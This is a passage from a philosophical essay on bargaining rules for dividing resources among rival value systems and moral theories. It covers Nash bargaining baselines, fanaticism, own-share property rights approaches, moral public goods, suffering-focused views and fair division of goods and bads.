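The repair also prevents a party from losing its share because it is tolerant. When A considered B's use of resources half as good as its own, the Nash solution with equal weights gave everything to B if gains were measured from an empty universe. An empty universe isn't on the frontier, and A's lowest utility on the frontier is 0.5, when B has everything. If A receives a share x of the resources, A gains 0.5x and B gains 1 − x, so the Nash solution splits the resources 50/50. If A instead considers B's use half as bad as its own is good, A's lowest utility is −0.5 and its gain is 1.5x, but the split is still 50/50, so A gains nothing by hiding its tolerance or pretending to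 be harmed.

But the repair doesn't help when a terrible option is slightly better than all the others on one theory. Suppose the rat experiment were worth 10.1 on the humans-only theory instead of 0. It would then be the best option on that theory, so it would belong to the frontier and lower the worst point to (−50, 0), and a1 would win. At 9.9, a1 would be better than the experiment on both theories, so the worst point would stay at (10, 0) and a3 would win. A difference of 0.2 in the value of a project that Abdullah funds in neither case would decide whether he pays for cash transfers or disease eradication.

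### Views with more to lose

The effect can be far larger when one party cares about the whole universe and another about its own neighbourhood. A comment on the essay by John gives an example from a team that built Nash bargaining into a model of a moral parliament, very probably Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool. The commenter's team found the results very sensitive to the choice of default.

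In the example, one worldview cares linearly about everyone's suffering, and the other cares only about what happens locally. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth (2, 10) to the two worldviews and option B is worth (4, 6), so B has the higher product, 24 against 20. Compared with the worst possible outcome, A is worth (10,002, 12) and B is worth (10,004, 8), so A has the higher product, about 120,000 against 80,000.

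Moving the baseline to the worst outcome added 10,000 to the first worldview's gains and 2 to the second's. B doubled the first worldview's gain over the status quo, but it raises that worldview's gain over the worst outcome by only 0.02 percent, while still cutting the second worldview's by a third. To win now, B would have to be worth more than 5,003 over the status quo to the first worldview, instead of 4.

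A small improvement for one party raises the logarithm of the product by roughly that party's weight times the improvement, divided by the party's total gain so far. At option A, with the status quo as the baseline, one unit for the first worldview counts five times as much as one unit for the second. With the worst outcome as the baseline, one unit for the second worldview counts as much as 833 for the first. A worldview that could lose an enormous amount therefore has very little influence over ordinary choices, in which nobody is considering that loss.

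Another comment in the same discussion informally describes Nash bargaining as asking everyone to rate outcomes from 1 to 10 and choosing the outcome with the highest product of ratings. If people give a 1 to the worst outcome they can imagine, the baseline is just below it. Someone who cares about suffering everywhere would then have to give both A and B a 10, because the difference between them is tiny compared with how far either is from a universe of torture. The local worldview could still express a strong preference between A and B.

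A defender can reply that the first worldview has received most of what it wants, which is to avoid the catastrophe. The product also protects a party more strongly as that party gets closer to its worst outcome. An option that leaves any party at its worst outcome has a product of zero, so it ranks below any option that leaves every party even slightly better off than its worst.

However, that protection is weak far from the worst outcome. Suppose we add an option C that is worth 3,000 less than the status quo to the first worldview and 22 more to the second. Measured from the worst outcome, its gains are 7,000 and 24, and their product, 168,000, is higher than A's. The rule therefore chooses C, even though the first worldview's loss is 1,500 times the difference between A and B on its own scale. With the status quo as baseline, C would not be a candidate. Removing everyone's veto also removes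 their assurance that an agreement won't leave them worse off than they are now, so the first worldview would refuse C if it could.

Using the worst outcome as the baseline also requires difficult predictions. The parties have to agree on how bad things could get, and for a view that is linear in suffering, this depends on the size of the universe. If astronomers again found that the universe was far larger than they had thought, as they did in the 1920s, the worst outcome for such a view would become vastly worse, and the view would lose nearly all its influence over choices about Earth. If there is no limit to how bad an outcome could be, there is no worst outcome to use as the baseline. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this case by assuming that the available utilities are bounded.

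### How a theory with 1 percent credence can decide

A theory with vast possible losses can have so little influence that it loses to a theory somebody barely believes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the exact condition for two options, X and Y, where the first theory prefers X and the second prefers Y. The Nash solution is Y for certain if and only if

**p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(X) − u₁(Y)) / (u₁(Y) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(Y) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(Y) − u₂(X))]**

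Here u₁(d) and u₂(d) are the two theories' utilities at the baseline, and both theories rank Y above it. (If the two sides are exactly equal, the solution is also Y.)

The condition follows from asking whether a small step away from Y is worth taking. Starting with Y for certain, shift a tiny probability e to X. The first theory gains e(u₁(X) − u₁(Y)). To find how much this adds to the logarithm of the product, multiply by p₁ and divide by the theory's gain at Y, which is u₁(Y) − u₁(d). The second theory loses e(u₂(Y) − u₂(X)), and we multiply that by p₂ and divide by u₂(Y) − u₂(d). The step isn't worth taking if the second amount is larger:

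p₂(u₂(Y) − u₂(X))/(u₂(Y) − u₂(d)) > p₁(u₁(X) − u₁(Y))/(u₁(Y) − u₁(d))

Rearranging gives the condition. Larger steps aren't worth taking either, because as the step grows, the first theory's gain counts for proportionally less and the second theory's loss counts for proportionally more.

If X and Y are the only options and the worst point is the baseline, the condition cannot hold. The first theory's worst outcome is then Y, so u₁(Y) − u₁(d) is zero and the first fraction is unbounded. By Proposition 1, a theory with 1 percent credence gets a 1 percent chance of its favourite option. The condition can hold only if the first theory's baseline is below Y, which happens if the list also contains something much worse.

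Suppose the first theory, with 99 percent credence, values X at 10 and Y at 0, while the second values X at 0 and Y at 10. Add a disaster worth −2,000 to the first theory and 0 to the second. The worst point is (−2,000, 0). The left side of the condition is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101, and the right side is (10/2,000) × (10/10) = 0.005. The condition holds, so the theory with 1 percent credence gets Y for certain.

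The takeover is gradual. If the disaster is worth −L to the first theory, the probability of Y is 1 percent × (1 + L/10), up to a maximum of 100 percent:

| Value of the disaster to the first theory | Probability of Y |
|---|---|
| No disaster on the list | 1% |
| −100 | 11% |
| −500 | 51% |
| −990 or worse | 100% |

Philosophers usually worry about fanaticism in the opposite situation, where the improbable theory has enormous stakes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. A weighted sum can lead to this if there are enough insects. In the example above, multiplying the second theory's utilities by a billion changes nothing. That theory determines the choice because the theory Heiyau believes assigns a huge loss to a disaster that neither theory recommends.

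Calculating the worst point from the Pareto frontier solves the problem in this example and returns the probability of Y to 1 percent. The disaster is not on the frontier, because X is better for the first theory and equally good for the second. But if the disaster were worth 10.1 to the second theory, it would be on the frontier as that theory's favourite, and the solution would again be Y for certain. The 1 percent theory would have this influence because its favourite option is a catastrophe for the other theory.

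Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave readers to judge whether this result is a fault, because they think it unclear whether fanaticism is objectionable or whether any reasonable rule can avoid it. They find the result easy to explain, since the theory with 99 percent credence has a very weak bargaining position, but they acknowledge that this won't reassure anyone who finds fanaticism objectionable. Overall, they consider the Nash solution somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than a weighted sum. They still tentatively prefer the weighted sum for other reasons, and they name fanaticism as the most plausible reason to disagree with them.

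## Each value system's own share as baseline

Each view receives a share of the resources in proportion to its weight. The own-share baseline is the outcome when every share is used as its view recommends, and only voluntary trades can change that outcome. A view with 1 percent credence can't take over a decision, because it starts with 1 percent of the resources and has to trade for the rest.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, begin with Jane, who wants to give away her fortune. One theory implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and another that she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money according to her credences. Maximizing a credence-weighted sum rarely recommends this, but using each theory's own share as the baseline does. If Jane has 60 percent credence in the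 first theory, deworming gets 60 percent of the money and the soup kitchens get 40. No trade would improve this division by both theories' standards, so it doesn't change.

Using each value system's own share as the baseline avoids comparing utilities across value systems. Each system's preferences only have to show which deals are better than its own share, just as Nash's barterers could swap a book for a pen without asking whose pleasure was greater.

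This also means that the stakes don't affect the shares. If Jane moved her credence from one theory to a version on which everything is a hundred times as important, a weighted sum could change completely, but her own-share division would stay the same. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, replies that "a hundred times as important" is meaningless across theories. Suppose we equate one unit of total happiness on the total view with one unit of average happiness on the average view. Raising the population from 6 to 24 billion while halving average happiness then matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. Other exchange rates give absurd results in other cases. This reply won't satisfy someone who thinks that some theories have more at stake than others.

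### Three versions

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) gives an informal version. A person unsure about morality imagines several sub-agents, each fully committed to one theory and holding money and time in proportion to the person's credence in it. Each spends its own share if their priorities are unrelated, but they can trade if their priorities conflict. For example, one sub-agent might want to save lives while another thinks the Earth is overpopulated and wants fewer people. Their spending would cancel out, so both do better by funding something they consider nearly as good, such as reducing poverty.

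Plant notes that the deal may fail if one side has £1,000 and the other £1, because the richer side would rather put up with a little opposition than abandon its favourite cause. With linear values, a smaller deal still works, in which each side moves £1 to reducing poverty and the richer side leaves its other £999 with its favourite cause.

Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution to choose among trades. In one of their cases, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that creating people is wrong. She can spend a fraction f of her money on fertility treatment, c on contraception and m on malaria nets. The two theories value the result at

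10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each theory spends half of the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel and both theories get 0, the same as if Jane had burned the money. The product of their gains over that baseline is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets. Each theory then gets 3.

Lloyd avoids the Nash solution because it requires theories to rank gambles in the standard way, and some don't, such as those that give extra weight to a gamble's worst result. His alternative, Position Maximin, uses only rankings. It lists the outcomes on the Pareto frontier that nobody considers worse than the baseline, then scores each outcome for each party by the fraction of the list that the party considers no better. The solution is the outcome with the highest minimum score. Suppose three parties rank the listed outcomes, from best to worst, as X,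 Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. Y wins because nobody ranks it lower than second, while X and Z are each ranked last by somebody.

Trades can also cover several decisions. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person has 100 units to spend now on D or E, and another 100 to spend later on E or F. One theory values each unit spent on D, E and F at 10, 2 and 1, and the other values them at 1, 2 and 10. With equal shares and no trade, each theory ends up with a total value of 750. If the first theory controls all the spending now and the second controls all of it later, each gets 1,100.

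This helps with the problem that separate decisions can produce worse results than a single large one, as they did for Jenny. Kaczmarek and colleagues add the rule that a single decision includes everything the person can decide now. Jenny can settle both of her choices today, so they count as one decision, which doesn't include the later choices in her life that she can't settle yet.

Lloyd recalculates the trades whenever the person's evidence or credences change, as if the person had always known what they know now. In his example, one theory trades away influence today as insurance against a 20 percent chance that a second budget of 100 units will arrive. The contract assigns about 75 of those units to the theory's preferred use, but if the budget arrives, the recalculation reduces this to 55. That is reasonable for one person, who needn't be bound by old beliefs, but rival groups dividing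 galaxies would have little reason to buy insurance that is reduced once the event it covers happens.

### Own shares and the random-dictator point

The random-dictator baseline is Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's lottery, in which each theory makes the whole decision with a probability equal to its weight. Suppose that A has a weight of 0.6 and B has 0.4. The lottery gives A a 60 percent chance of the whole unit and B a 40 percent chance, so their expected utilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing the unit 60/40 gives them the same utilities with certainty. The two baselines always match when every view's value is linear in the division of resources, because a chance of everything is then worth as much as the corresponding share. In that case, the Nash solution from the worst point also gives a 60/40 split, by Proposition 1.

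Lloyd shows that these baselines can lead to different divisions when values aren't linear. A donor has 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. The health theory's utility is the square root of the share that goes to health, and the other theory's utility is linear in what remains. For the health theory, a 60 percent chance of the whole budget is worth 0.6, the same as a guaranteed 36 percent of the budget, since √0.36 = 0.6. Any guaranteed share above 36 percent is therefore better than the lottery on that theory. With the credences as exponents, the Nash solution gives health about half of the budget if gains are measured from the lottery, about 43 percent if they are measured from the worst point, and 60 percent if they are measured from each theory's own share.

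Lloyd sees no reason why health should lose money because the theory that favours it is averse to risk. A defender of the lottery could answer that half the budget already gives the health theory 71 percent of its maximum utility, but gives the other theory only 50 percent. But this answer compares utilities between theories, which the own-share approach is meant to avoid.

Using each value system's own share as the baseline doesn't prevent gambling. If A and B had equal shares and both held Tomasik's view about large brains, on which a coin toss for all the resources is better than a guaranteed half, they would agree to stake their shares on the toss.

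### Choices that can't be divided

Sometimes there is no resource to divide, or dividing it would be a disaster. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, water is about to flood two mineshafts, with 10 giraffes trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. Someone has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, on which the animals count equally, and Shelly Kagan's, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

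| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

If each view got half of the bricks, all the animals would die. Kaczmarek et al. and Lloyd instead use a lottery in which each view's chance of making the decision equals the person's credence in that view. The views can make contracts before the draw. Without a contract, Singer's view can expect 15 and Kagan's 7.5. Blocking neither shaft gives them 16 and 8, so they agree to block neither, whichever view wins.

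Often no contract is possible. Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in a theory that favours pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 90 percent in a theory that forbids it. Any change in the chance of a push is better for one theory and worse for the other, so the lottery goes ahead with a 10 percent chance of a push. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. The three also propose an alternative, which is to bargain as if the lottery were real but then choose the option most likely to win it, so the man is not pushed.

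The alternative makes more sense for the trolley than for a large estate. If a whole universe could only go to one view, a view with 51 percent of the tickets would get everything, and a view with 49 percent would lose the protection its own share was supposed to provide.

When there are many indivisible units, Lloyd holds a separate lottery for each. With 20 billion galaxies, a view with 60 percent of the tickets would almost certainly receive between 59.998 and 60.002 percent of the galaxies.

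Plant considers lotteries unappealing for ordinary choices because they ignore the stakes. Suppose someone in a restaurant has 40 percent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 percent credence that it is fine. The second view could prevail because it has more credence, but it might then lose some cooperation later, since both views are entitled to a share of the person's future money and time. Plant expects them to agree on a salad now, perhaps in return for more charity work later. Such an agreement requires future decisions to bargain over, and a single division of nearly all resources leaves few.

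### When trade occurs

With equal weights, the own-share baseline puts A and B at (0.5, 0.5). This point is already on the Pareto frontier, so A and B do not trade.

There may also be a joint use of resources that would be worth 0.7 to each view if it received the whole unit. If A and B each move 0.1 of the resources to this use, each loses 0.1 from its own use and gains 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. They continue until all the resources go to the joint use and each has 0.7, which is also the Nash solution. If the joint use were worth less than 0.5 to each, moving any amount to it would leave at least one of them worse off.

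Unequal shares don't change this threshold, but they do limit how much goes into the joint use. If A starts with 0.8 and B with 0.2, putting everything into the joint use would leave A worse off, with 0.7. The Nash solution with equal exponents puts about 48 percent of the resources into the joint use and leaves the rest to A, which gives A about 0.86 and B 0.33.

Rethink Priorities gives a similar rule of thumb: two worldviews will rarely compromise on a project unless it is at least half as promising as the favourite of each. In its Moral Parliament Tool, where each worldview spends its own share by default, bargains were fairly rare. The main worldviews in effective altruism each prioritise a group that matters much less to the others, such as animals, people alive today or future generations. A project like pandemic prevention may appeal to several of them, but it has to be very good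 by each one's standards to justify giving up their favourites.

Builders of such a tool also report that compromises appear when the default is a neutral zero, but that many of the bargainers would rather have their own share of the budget. For example, suppose A's utility is the square root of its share and B's is linear, with equal bargaining weights. If gains are measured from zero, both gain from almost any division, and the Nash solution gives A a third of the resources, so A would rather keep its own half.

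An own-share division may already be on the frontier, as it is for A and B, so a small number of bargains doesn't mean that resources are being wasted. But when trade is rare, the initial shares largely determine the final ones.

### Goods that many views value

Trade could become much more important when there are many owners. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* gives an example in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as civilizations of happy people. They value both linearly, but each values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the common good.

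Acting alone, each value system uses its one galaxy for the simulations. If they all switch to the common good, each gets a million galaxies of something it values a thousandth as much per galaxy, so each gets a thousand times as much value as it would alone.

The calculation for A and B extends to n owners with equal shares. If the common good is worth a fraction v of each owner's favourite use, switching everything to the common good multiplies each owner's utility by n × v, so everyone gains if v is above 1/n. With two owners, that threshold is one half, and v = 0.7 gives a multiplier of 1.4. With a million owners, the threshold is one in a million, and v = 0.001 gives a multiplier of 1,000. Forethought contrasts this with two owners who try to satisfy both their values in both galaxies. If they value resources linearly, even a perfect solution only doubles each owner's utility.

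Voluntary trade has trouble reaching this result. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy, and each person values a galaxy used for the common good at 1 and a galaxy of their own simulations at 1,000. If everyone joins, each person gets 1,000,000. Someone who stays out while the others join gets 999,999 from the others' galaxies and 1,000 from their own, so everyone prefers to let the others contribute. If a single refusal cancelled the whole deal, nobody would gain by refusing, but among a million people at least one would probably refuse anyway. Forethought hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even change their values to avoid contributing.

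Forethought prefers to spread power widely and let a government tax people for common goods they vote for. This gives up the rule that only voluntary trades count. A tax can leave every owner better off than the own-share baseline, but it can also take money from people who don't value what it buys. Forethought acknowledges that governments today do this to minorities.

The argument also depends on what people want. Someone who always spends a fixed fraction of their income on moral causes won't spend more when cooperation makes each dollar achieve more. People may also cooperate in smaller groups. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to the nation at 0.01 per unit of resources and a universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion compatriots on benefits to the nation is worth ten times as much to the nationalist as cooperating with ten billion people on the universal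 good. Some groups could also fund things that others dislike, which would leave those others below their baselines.

### Who decides the shares?

When no trade takes place, each view keeps its starting share. For A and B, the method therefore returns whatever shares somebody put into it, so a critic can say that it assumes its answer. By analogy with markets, Kaczmarek and colleagues describe each theory's endowment as its "fair share" of property rights. But the analogy only helps explain how owners trade, so the initial shares still need a justification.

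When one person is uncertain between value systems, their credences are the obvious shares, but there is no equally obvious measure for rival groups. If supporters of value system A are 70 percent of the population but own 20 percent of the wealth, A's share could be either number. Even if the groups agree on a percentage, they still have to decide whether it applies to galaxies, mass or usable energy, although trade could correct some of the mismatch between what they own and what they need.

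Dividing a view into several versions can also affect the result. Plant considers internal bargaining robust to this, and this holds for the shares, because two halves of a 60 percent share still add up to 60 percent. But the division can change how the gains from trade are split. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash solution with equal exponents, so a view that counts as two bargainers counts twice in the product. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4 and the joint use worth 0.7, A keeps about 5 percent of the resources for its own use. If A counts as two identical views with 0.3 each, A's own use gets about 17 percent. Using the shares as exponents, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do with credences, would solve this.

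A defender can reply that every baseline assigns entitlements, even one that isn't defined by ownership. The outcome without agreement entitles each party to whatever its strength would win. The empty universe entitles nobody to resources, but lets each party refuse any division it considers worse than nothing. The worst outcome lets no party insist on anything. The Nash solution also needs weights when it starts from the empty universe or the worst outcome, and for A and B those weights become the shares. Someone who accepts weights of 0.6 and 0.4 there has little reason to object when those numbers produce the same 60/40 split here.

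The reply shows that the other baselines need a justification too, but it doesn't establish which shares are right. It also won't persuade a party that can do better by refusing. The case for using each party's own share as the baseline is therefore strongest where nobody can refuse, as with theories held by one person, or where the parties accept the shares before they know who has the advantage.

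## Value systems that count resource use as bad

Under an own-share baseline, each view's supporters use their share as the view recommends. Some views recommend leaving the share unused, and their supporters would prefer everyone else's share to stay unused too. They have a sign dispute with supporters of views that value flourishing lives, meaning that the two sides disagree about whether settling a galaxy is better or worse than leaving it empty.

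### What these views object to

Suffering-focused views make reducing suffering the first priority. In an introduction to these views, Knutsson and Vinding write that the main concern is usually severe suffering, not mere discomfort. Negative utilitarianism is the best-known of these views. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* disputes the claim that philosophers don't support it, citing Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who describe themselves "as members of the negative utilitarian family", and Clark Wolf, who defends a negative version of critical-level utilitarianism for population choices.

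The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is still Smart's, that its supporters should welcome the painless killing of everyone. Simon Knutsson (2017) thinks it is a mistake to prefer traditional utilitarianism for this reason, because a traditional utilitarian would also have to kill everyone if that made room for enough happier beings. The website Socrethics describes another response, in which human rights limit what anyone may do to improve the world. Negative utilitarians who accept that limit would promote their view as a political party does in a democracy, so others could bargain with them.

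The antinatalist philosopher David Benatar, author of *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), bases one of his arguments against creating people on an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. He holds that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives someone. On this view, an empty galaxy's lack of pain is good, and its lack of pleasure is not bad because nobody is deprived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a philanthropic argument because it concerns the harm to those who would be born, whereas misanthropic arguments concern the harm that people do to others. Neither kind has to recommend killing. In a passage that Knutsson (2016) quotes, Benatar says it would be better if humanity became extinct "as a result of there being no new people".

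Other people want to preserve nature as it is. Tomasik quotes Ned Hettinger: "Respecting nature means respecting the ways in which nature trades values", which for Hettinger includes painful killings. Hettinger is talking about living ecosystems, but extending this attitude to lifeless planets would favour leaving them alone, however happy their settlers might be.

These views can all favour an empty galaxy, but they object to different uses of it:

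| Use of a lifeless galaxy | Negative utilitarianism | Benatar's asymmetry | Preservation of untouched nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines without minds | No worse than no use | No worse than no use | Bad |
| Minds that feel pleasure but never pain | No worse than no use | No worse than no use | Bad |
| Happy lives with some suffering | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Only preservation implies that all use is bad. The other two count only some kinds of use as bad, although those kinds might include nearly everything people would do with a galaxy. Benatar's argument assumes that everyone who comes into existence will suffer significant harm. Views with a positive critical level are narrower and count only the creation of lives below that level as bad.

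Whether a view counts resource use as bad can also depend on how much is used. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that if a view limits how much good things can add to the value of the future but not how much bad things can subtract, a tiny quantity of bad things could outweigh any utopia. Suppose that good lives reach their maximum total value of 1 within the Milky Way, and that each settled galaxy contains suffering worth −0.001. The Milky Way is then worth 0.999, the first thousand galaxies are worth 0 in total, and all 20 billion are worth about −20 million. Someone with this view would favor settling the Milky Way but object to settling most of the universe.

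### Dividing resources between A and C

On view C, all resource use is bad. If A uses a fraction x of the resources, A gains x and C loses x. Their utilities are (0, 0) if all the resources stay idle and (1, −1) if A uses them all. As in the dispute about paperclips, every value of x is on the Pareto frontier.

With equal weights, the Nash solution maximizes (x − d_A)(−x − d_C). The two gains always add up to −d_A − d_C, so their product is largest when they are equal, which happens at

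**x = (d_A − d_C)/2**

If the baseline is the empty universe, then d = (0, 0) and x = 0. C vetoes any resource use by A, because it would make C worse off than the baseline.

If the baseline is a default in which A uses 80 percent of the resources, then d = (0.8, −0.8) and x = 0.8. Using less would make A worse off than the baseline, and using more would make C worse off, so nothing changes.

If each view's baseline is its own worst outcome, d = (0, −1) and x = 0.5. An equal-shares baseline also gives x = 0.5. A uses its half and C leaves its half idle, so d = (0.5, −0.5), and no trade can make both better off.

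Finally, suppose that without an agreement, a misaligned AI would use everything in a way that is worthless to A and as harmful to C as A's own use. The baseline is again (0, −1), and A uses half. But this time the baseline is a forecast, so both views have a reason to join. A gets half the universe instead of nothing, and C prevents half the harm.

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of utility, so the strength of C's objection doesn't affect any of these results. People who think that suffering matters far more than happiness may find this hard to accept.

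The Nash solution considers only outcomes that leave nobody below the baseline, and this restriction is essential here. With two views like C and the empty universe as the baseline, the three gains would be x, −x and −x. The two losses multiply to a positive number, so the product of all three is x³, which is largest when A uses everything. Without the restriction, maximizing the product would therefore choose the outcome that both objectors consider the worst.

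### A less harmful use

Suppose A can also use resources in a low-harm way that gives A 0.9 and C −0.1 per unit. The results change as follows:

| Baseline | Utilities of A and C at the baseline | Result with full-harm use only | Result when low-harm use is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | (0, 0) | Nothing used | Nothing used |
| Default in which A uses 0.8 | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.8 used | Everything used, low-harm |
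| Worst point | (0, −1) | 0.5 used | Everything used, low-harm |
| Equal shares | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 used | Everything used, low-harm |
| AI takeover, worthless to A | (0, −1) | 0.5 used | Everything used, low-harm |

Moving a unit of resources from idleness to low-harm use raises A's score by 0.9 and lowers C's by only 0.1. Moving that unit from low-harm to full-harm use raises A's score by only another 0.1 and lowers C's by another 0.9. The frontier therefore bends sharply at (0.9, −0.1), where all resources are in low-harm use.

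The Nash solution stays at this bend unless one view's gain there is more than nine times the other's. Each view gains 0.9 measured from the worst point and 0.4 measured from equal shares. Measured from the default in which A uses 80 percent, A gains 0.1 and C gains 0.7, which is still within the limit. But measured from the empty universe, C loses 0.1, which rules out the bend, as would a loss of only a millionth.

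The default still matters, though less than before. If A would use between 18 and 82 percent of the resources without an agreement, the solution is low-harm use of everything. If A would use 90 percent, about 44 percent of the resources stay in full-harm use and the rest switch to low-harm use. If A would use everything, it has nothing to gain from an agreement, so all the use is full-harm. If A would use only 9 percent, half of the resources go to low-harm use and the rest stay idle.

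Adding utilities also handles this case well. Suppose both views' utilities have a range of 1. When only full-harm use is possible, every x gives a total of x − x = 0, so all options tie. The low-harm use gives a total of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it wins. With unequal weights, it still wins as long as each view has a weight above 10 percent.

Tomasik gives an example of such a compromise. A robotics company trains its robots with an effective algorithm that makes them suffer, and campaigners want to ban it. The legislature allows the algorithm only where the company can show an ethics committee a clear need. The company keeps the most important uses, and the robots suffer much less.

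Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* uses the term "hybrid good" for something that serves two views at once, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Low-harm use is a hybrid good for A and C. It gives A 90 percent of the value of full-harm use and spares C 90 percent of the harm, although C would still prefer no use.

### C has no scale from zero to one

To put the baseline at 0 and the best outcome at 1, we divide each gain over the baseline by the difference in value between the two outcomes. This works for A if the baseline is the empty universe. For C, the empty universe is also the best outcome, so the difference is zero and the scale is undefined.

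Moorhouse and MacAskill also mention using the distance from the worst feasible future to extinction as the unit. If we treat extinction as an empty universe, this gives C a unit, since its utility runs from −1 to 0. But now A has no unit, because an empty universe is A's worst outcome. Using the distance from the worst outcome to the best gives both a unit. A's scale then runs from 0 to 1 and C's from −1 to 0, with the empty universe at 0 on each.

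Replacing the zero in the denominator with a small number would make C's influence depend entirely on an arbitrary choice. If someone assumes that C's best outcome is better than the empty universe by 0.001 and divides by that, full use has a value of −1,000 for C, compared with 1 for A, so a rule that adds these values leaves all resources unused. With 0.000001 instead, full use would have a value of −1,000,000 for C.

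### Dividing goods and bads together

Economists have a theory for dividing a bundle that contains both things people want and things they want to avoid. *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) starts from a rule for dividing goods in which everyone gets the same budget and prices adjust until people's purchases add up to exactly the bundle. When everything in the bundle is a good and utilities are linear, this rule gives the same result as maximizing the product of utilities, with zero utility set at having nothing to divide.

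When the bundle includes bads, some prices are negative, so taking on a chore gives a person more to spend on goods. Bogomolnaia and colleagues distinguish people who are "attracted" to the bundle, because some share of it would benefit them, from people who are "repulsed" by it, because no share would. They prove that every division problem is positive, null or negative.

*Dividing goods and bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a positive problem. Two people divide one unit of a good and one unit of a bad. The first values the good at 4 and the bad at −2, while the second values them at 1 and −5. If the first takes all of the bad and three quarters of the good, their utilities are 1 and 0.25. Of all the divisions that leave both people above zero, this one has the largest product of utilities.

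A problem is positive if every attracted person can end up above zero while every repulsed person stays at zero. The rule then maximizes the product of the attracted people's utilities. It leaves out the repulsed people because their zeros would make every product zero.

Now suppose the first person values the bad at −4. If the first person takes both items in full, both people have a utility of zero, and neither can do better without pushing the other below zero. This is a null problem, so the rule gives everyone zero and there are no gains to multiply.

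If the first person values the bad at −5, the problem is negative, meaning that no division leaves both people at zero or above. The first takes all of the good and 90 percent of the bad, the second takes the other 10 percent, and each has a utility of −0.5.

In a negative problem, the product of two negative utilities is positive and grows as both people become worse off, so maximizing it over all divisions would be absurd. Minimizing the product of the losses doesn't work either, because the product is zero if one person has no loss and the other bears the whole burden. Bogomolnaia and colleagues instead consider only efficient divisions with a loss for everyone, and look for critical points of the product of losses, such as a local maximum or minimum.

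There can be several such points. In another example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues, two people divide three bads, which the first values at −1, −3 and −1 and the second at −2, −1 and −1. The rule allows four pairs of utilities: (−1, −2), (−1.5, −1.5), (−2, −1) and about (−2.5, −0.83). They suggest choosing the pair on the efficient frontier with the largest product of losses, which is (−1.5, −1.5), but offer no specific moral argument for this choice.

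Their theorem also implies that a division never leaves one person above zero and another below. Other rules don't guarantee this. In the first example above, a rule that gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain over an equal split produces utilities of about 2.29 and −0.71.

### When people care about other people's shares

This theory can't settle the dispute between A and C, because its agents care only about their own bundles. Suppose three people divide one unit of an item that two of them like and the third dislikes. The rule splits it equally between the two who like it. The third gets none and is satisfied with a utility of zero. The division would be the same however much the third person disliked the item, or if they were indifferent to it.

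That is reasonable for an obnoxious pet that someone else is glad to take, but it is a mistake for C, which objects to anyone using the resources. If we apply the rule to A and C as though C cared only about its own bundle, A gets the whole universe, and the calculation gives C a utility of 0 although its true utility is −1.

We could include C's concern for what A does and keep the classification. A is attracted and C is repulsed, but A can't rise above zero without pushing C below it, so the problem is null and the resources stay idle. In the original theory, null problems are rare borderline cases in which the goods and bads balance exactly. Here, one view like C makes every division of the universe null. The result that a division is never good news for some and bad news for others, though appealing, then lets C veto a use that all the others agree on, even if it barely harms C.

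Economists call the effect of one person's share on another an "externality". According to *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* (2026), researchers have only recently developed a model of externalities for items that can't be split. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) lets each person value an item differently depending on who receives it. A galaxy is worth 0 to C if C receives it and −1 if A does.

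*Fair Allocation with Special Externalities* (Mishra, Padala and Gujar, 2021) studies the case closest to C, in which people gain or lose from items they don't receive, regardless of who else gets them. It shows that existing methods can often handle this case once the values are transformed. C values a galaxy at 0 if C receives it and at −1 if A does, so we can subtract the second value from the first to get 0 − (−1) = 1. C's values then match those of B, the view that values only its own use, and equal weights lead to an equal split. This amounts to measuring C's gains from its worst outcome.

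Mishra and colleagues also find that proportionality, a standard test of fairness, needs a new definition. With two people, the usual test requires each to get at least half of the value they would get from having everything. If C has everything and leaves it idle, C's utility is 0. Half of that is also 0, so the test is met for C only if the universe is completely idle. But A must use at least half for the test to be met for A, so no division meets it for both.

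*Externalities in Chore Division* (2023) describes another test, which a division fails if anyone would gain by swapping shares with someone else. If A has 80 percent of the resources and C has 20, C would gain from a swap because it could then leave 80 percent idle. If each has half, a swap changes nothing. Only the equal split passes for both A and C.

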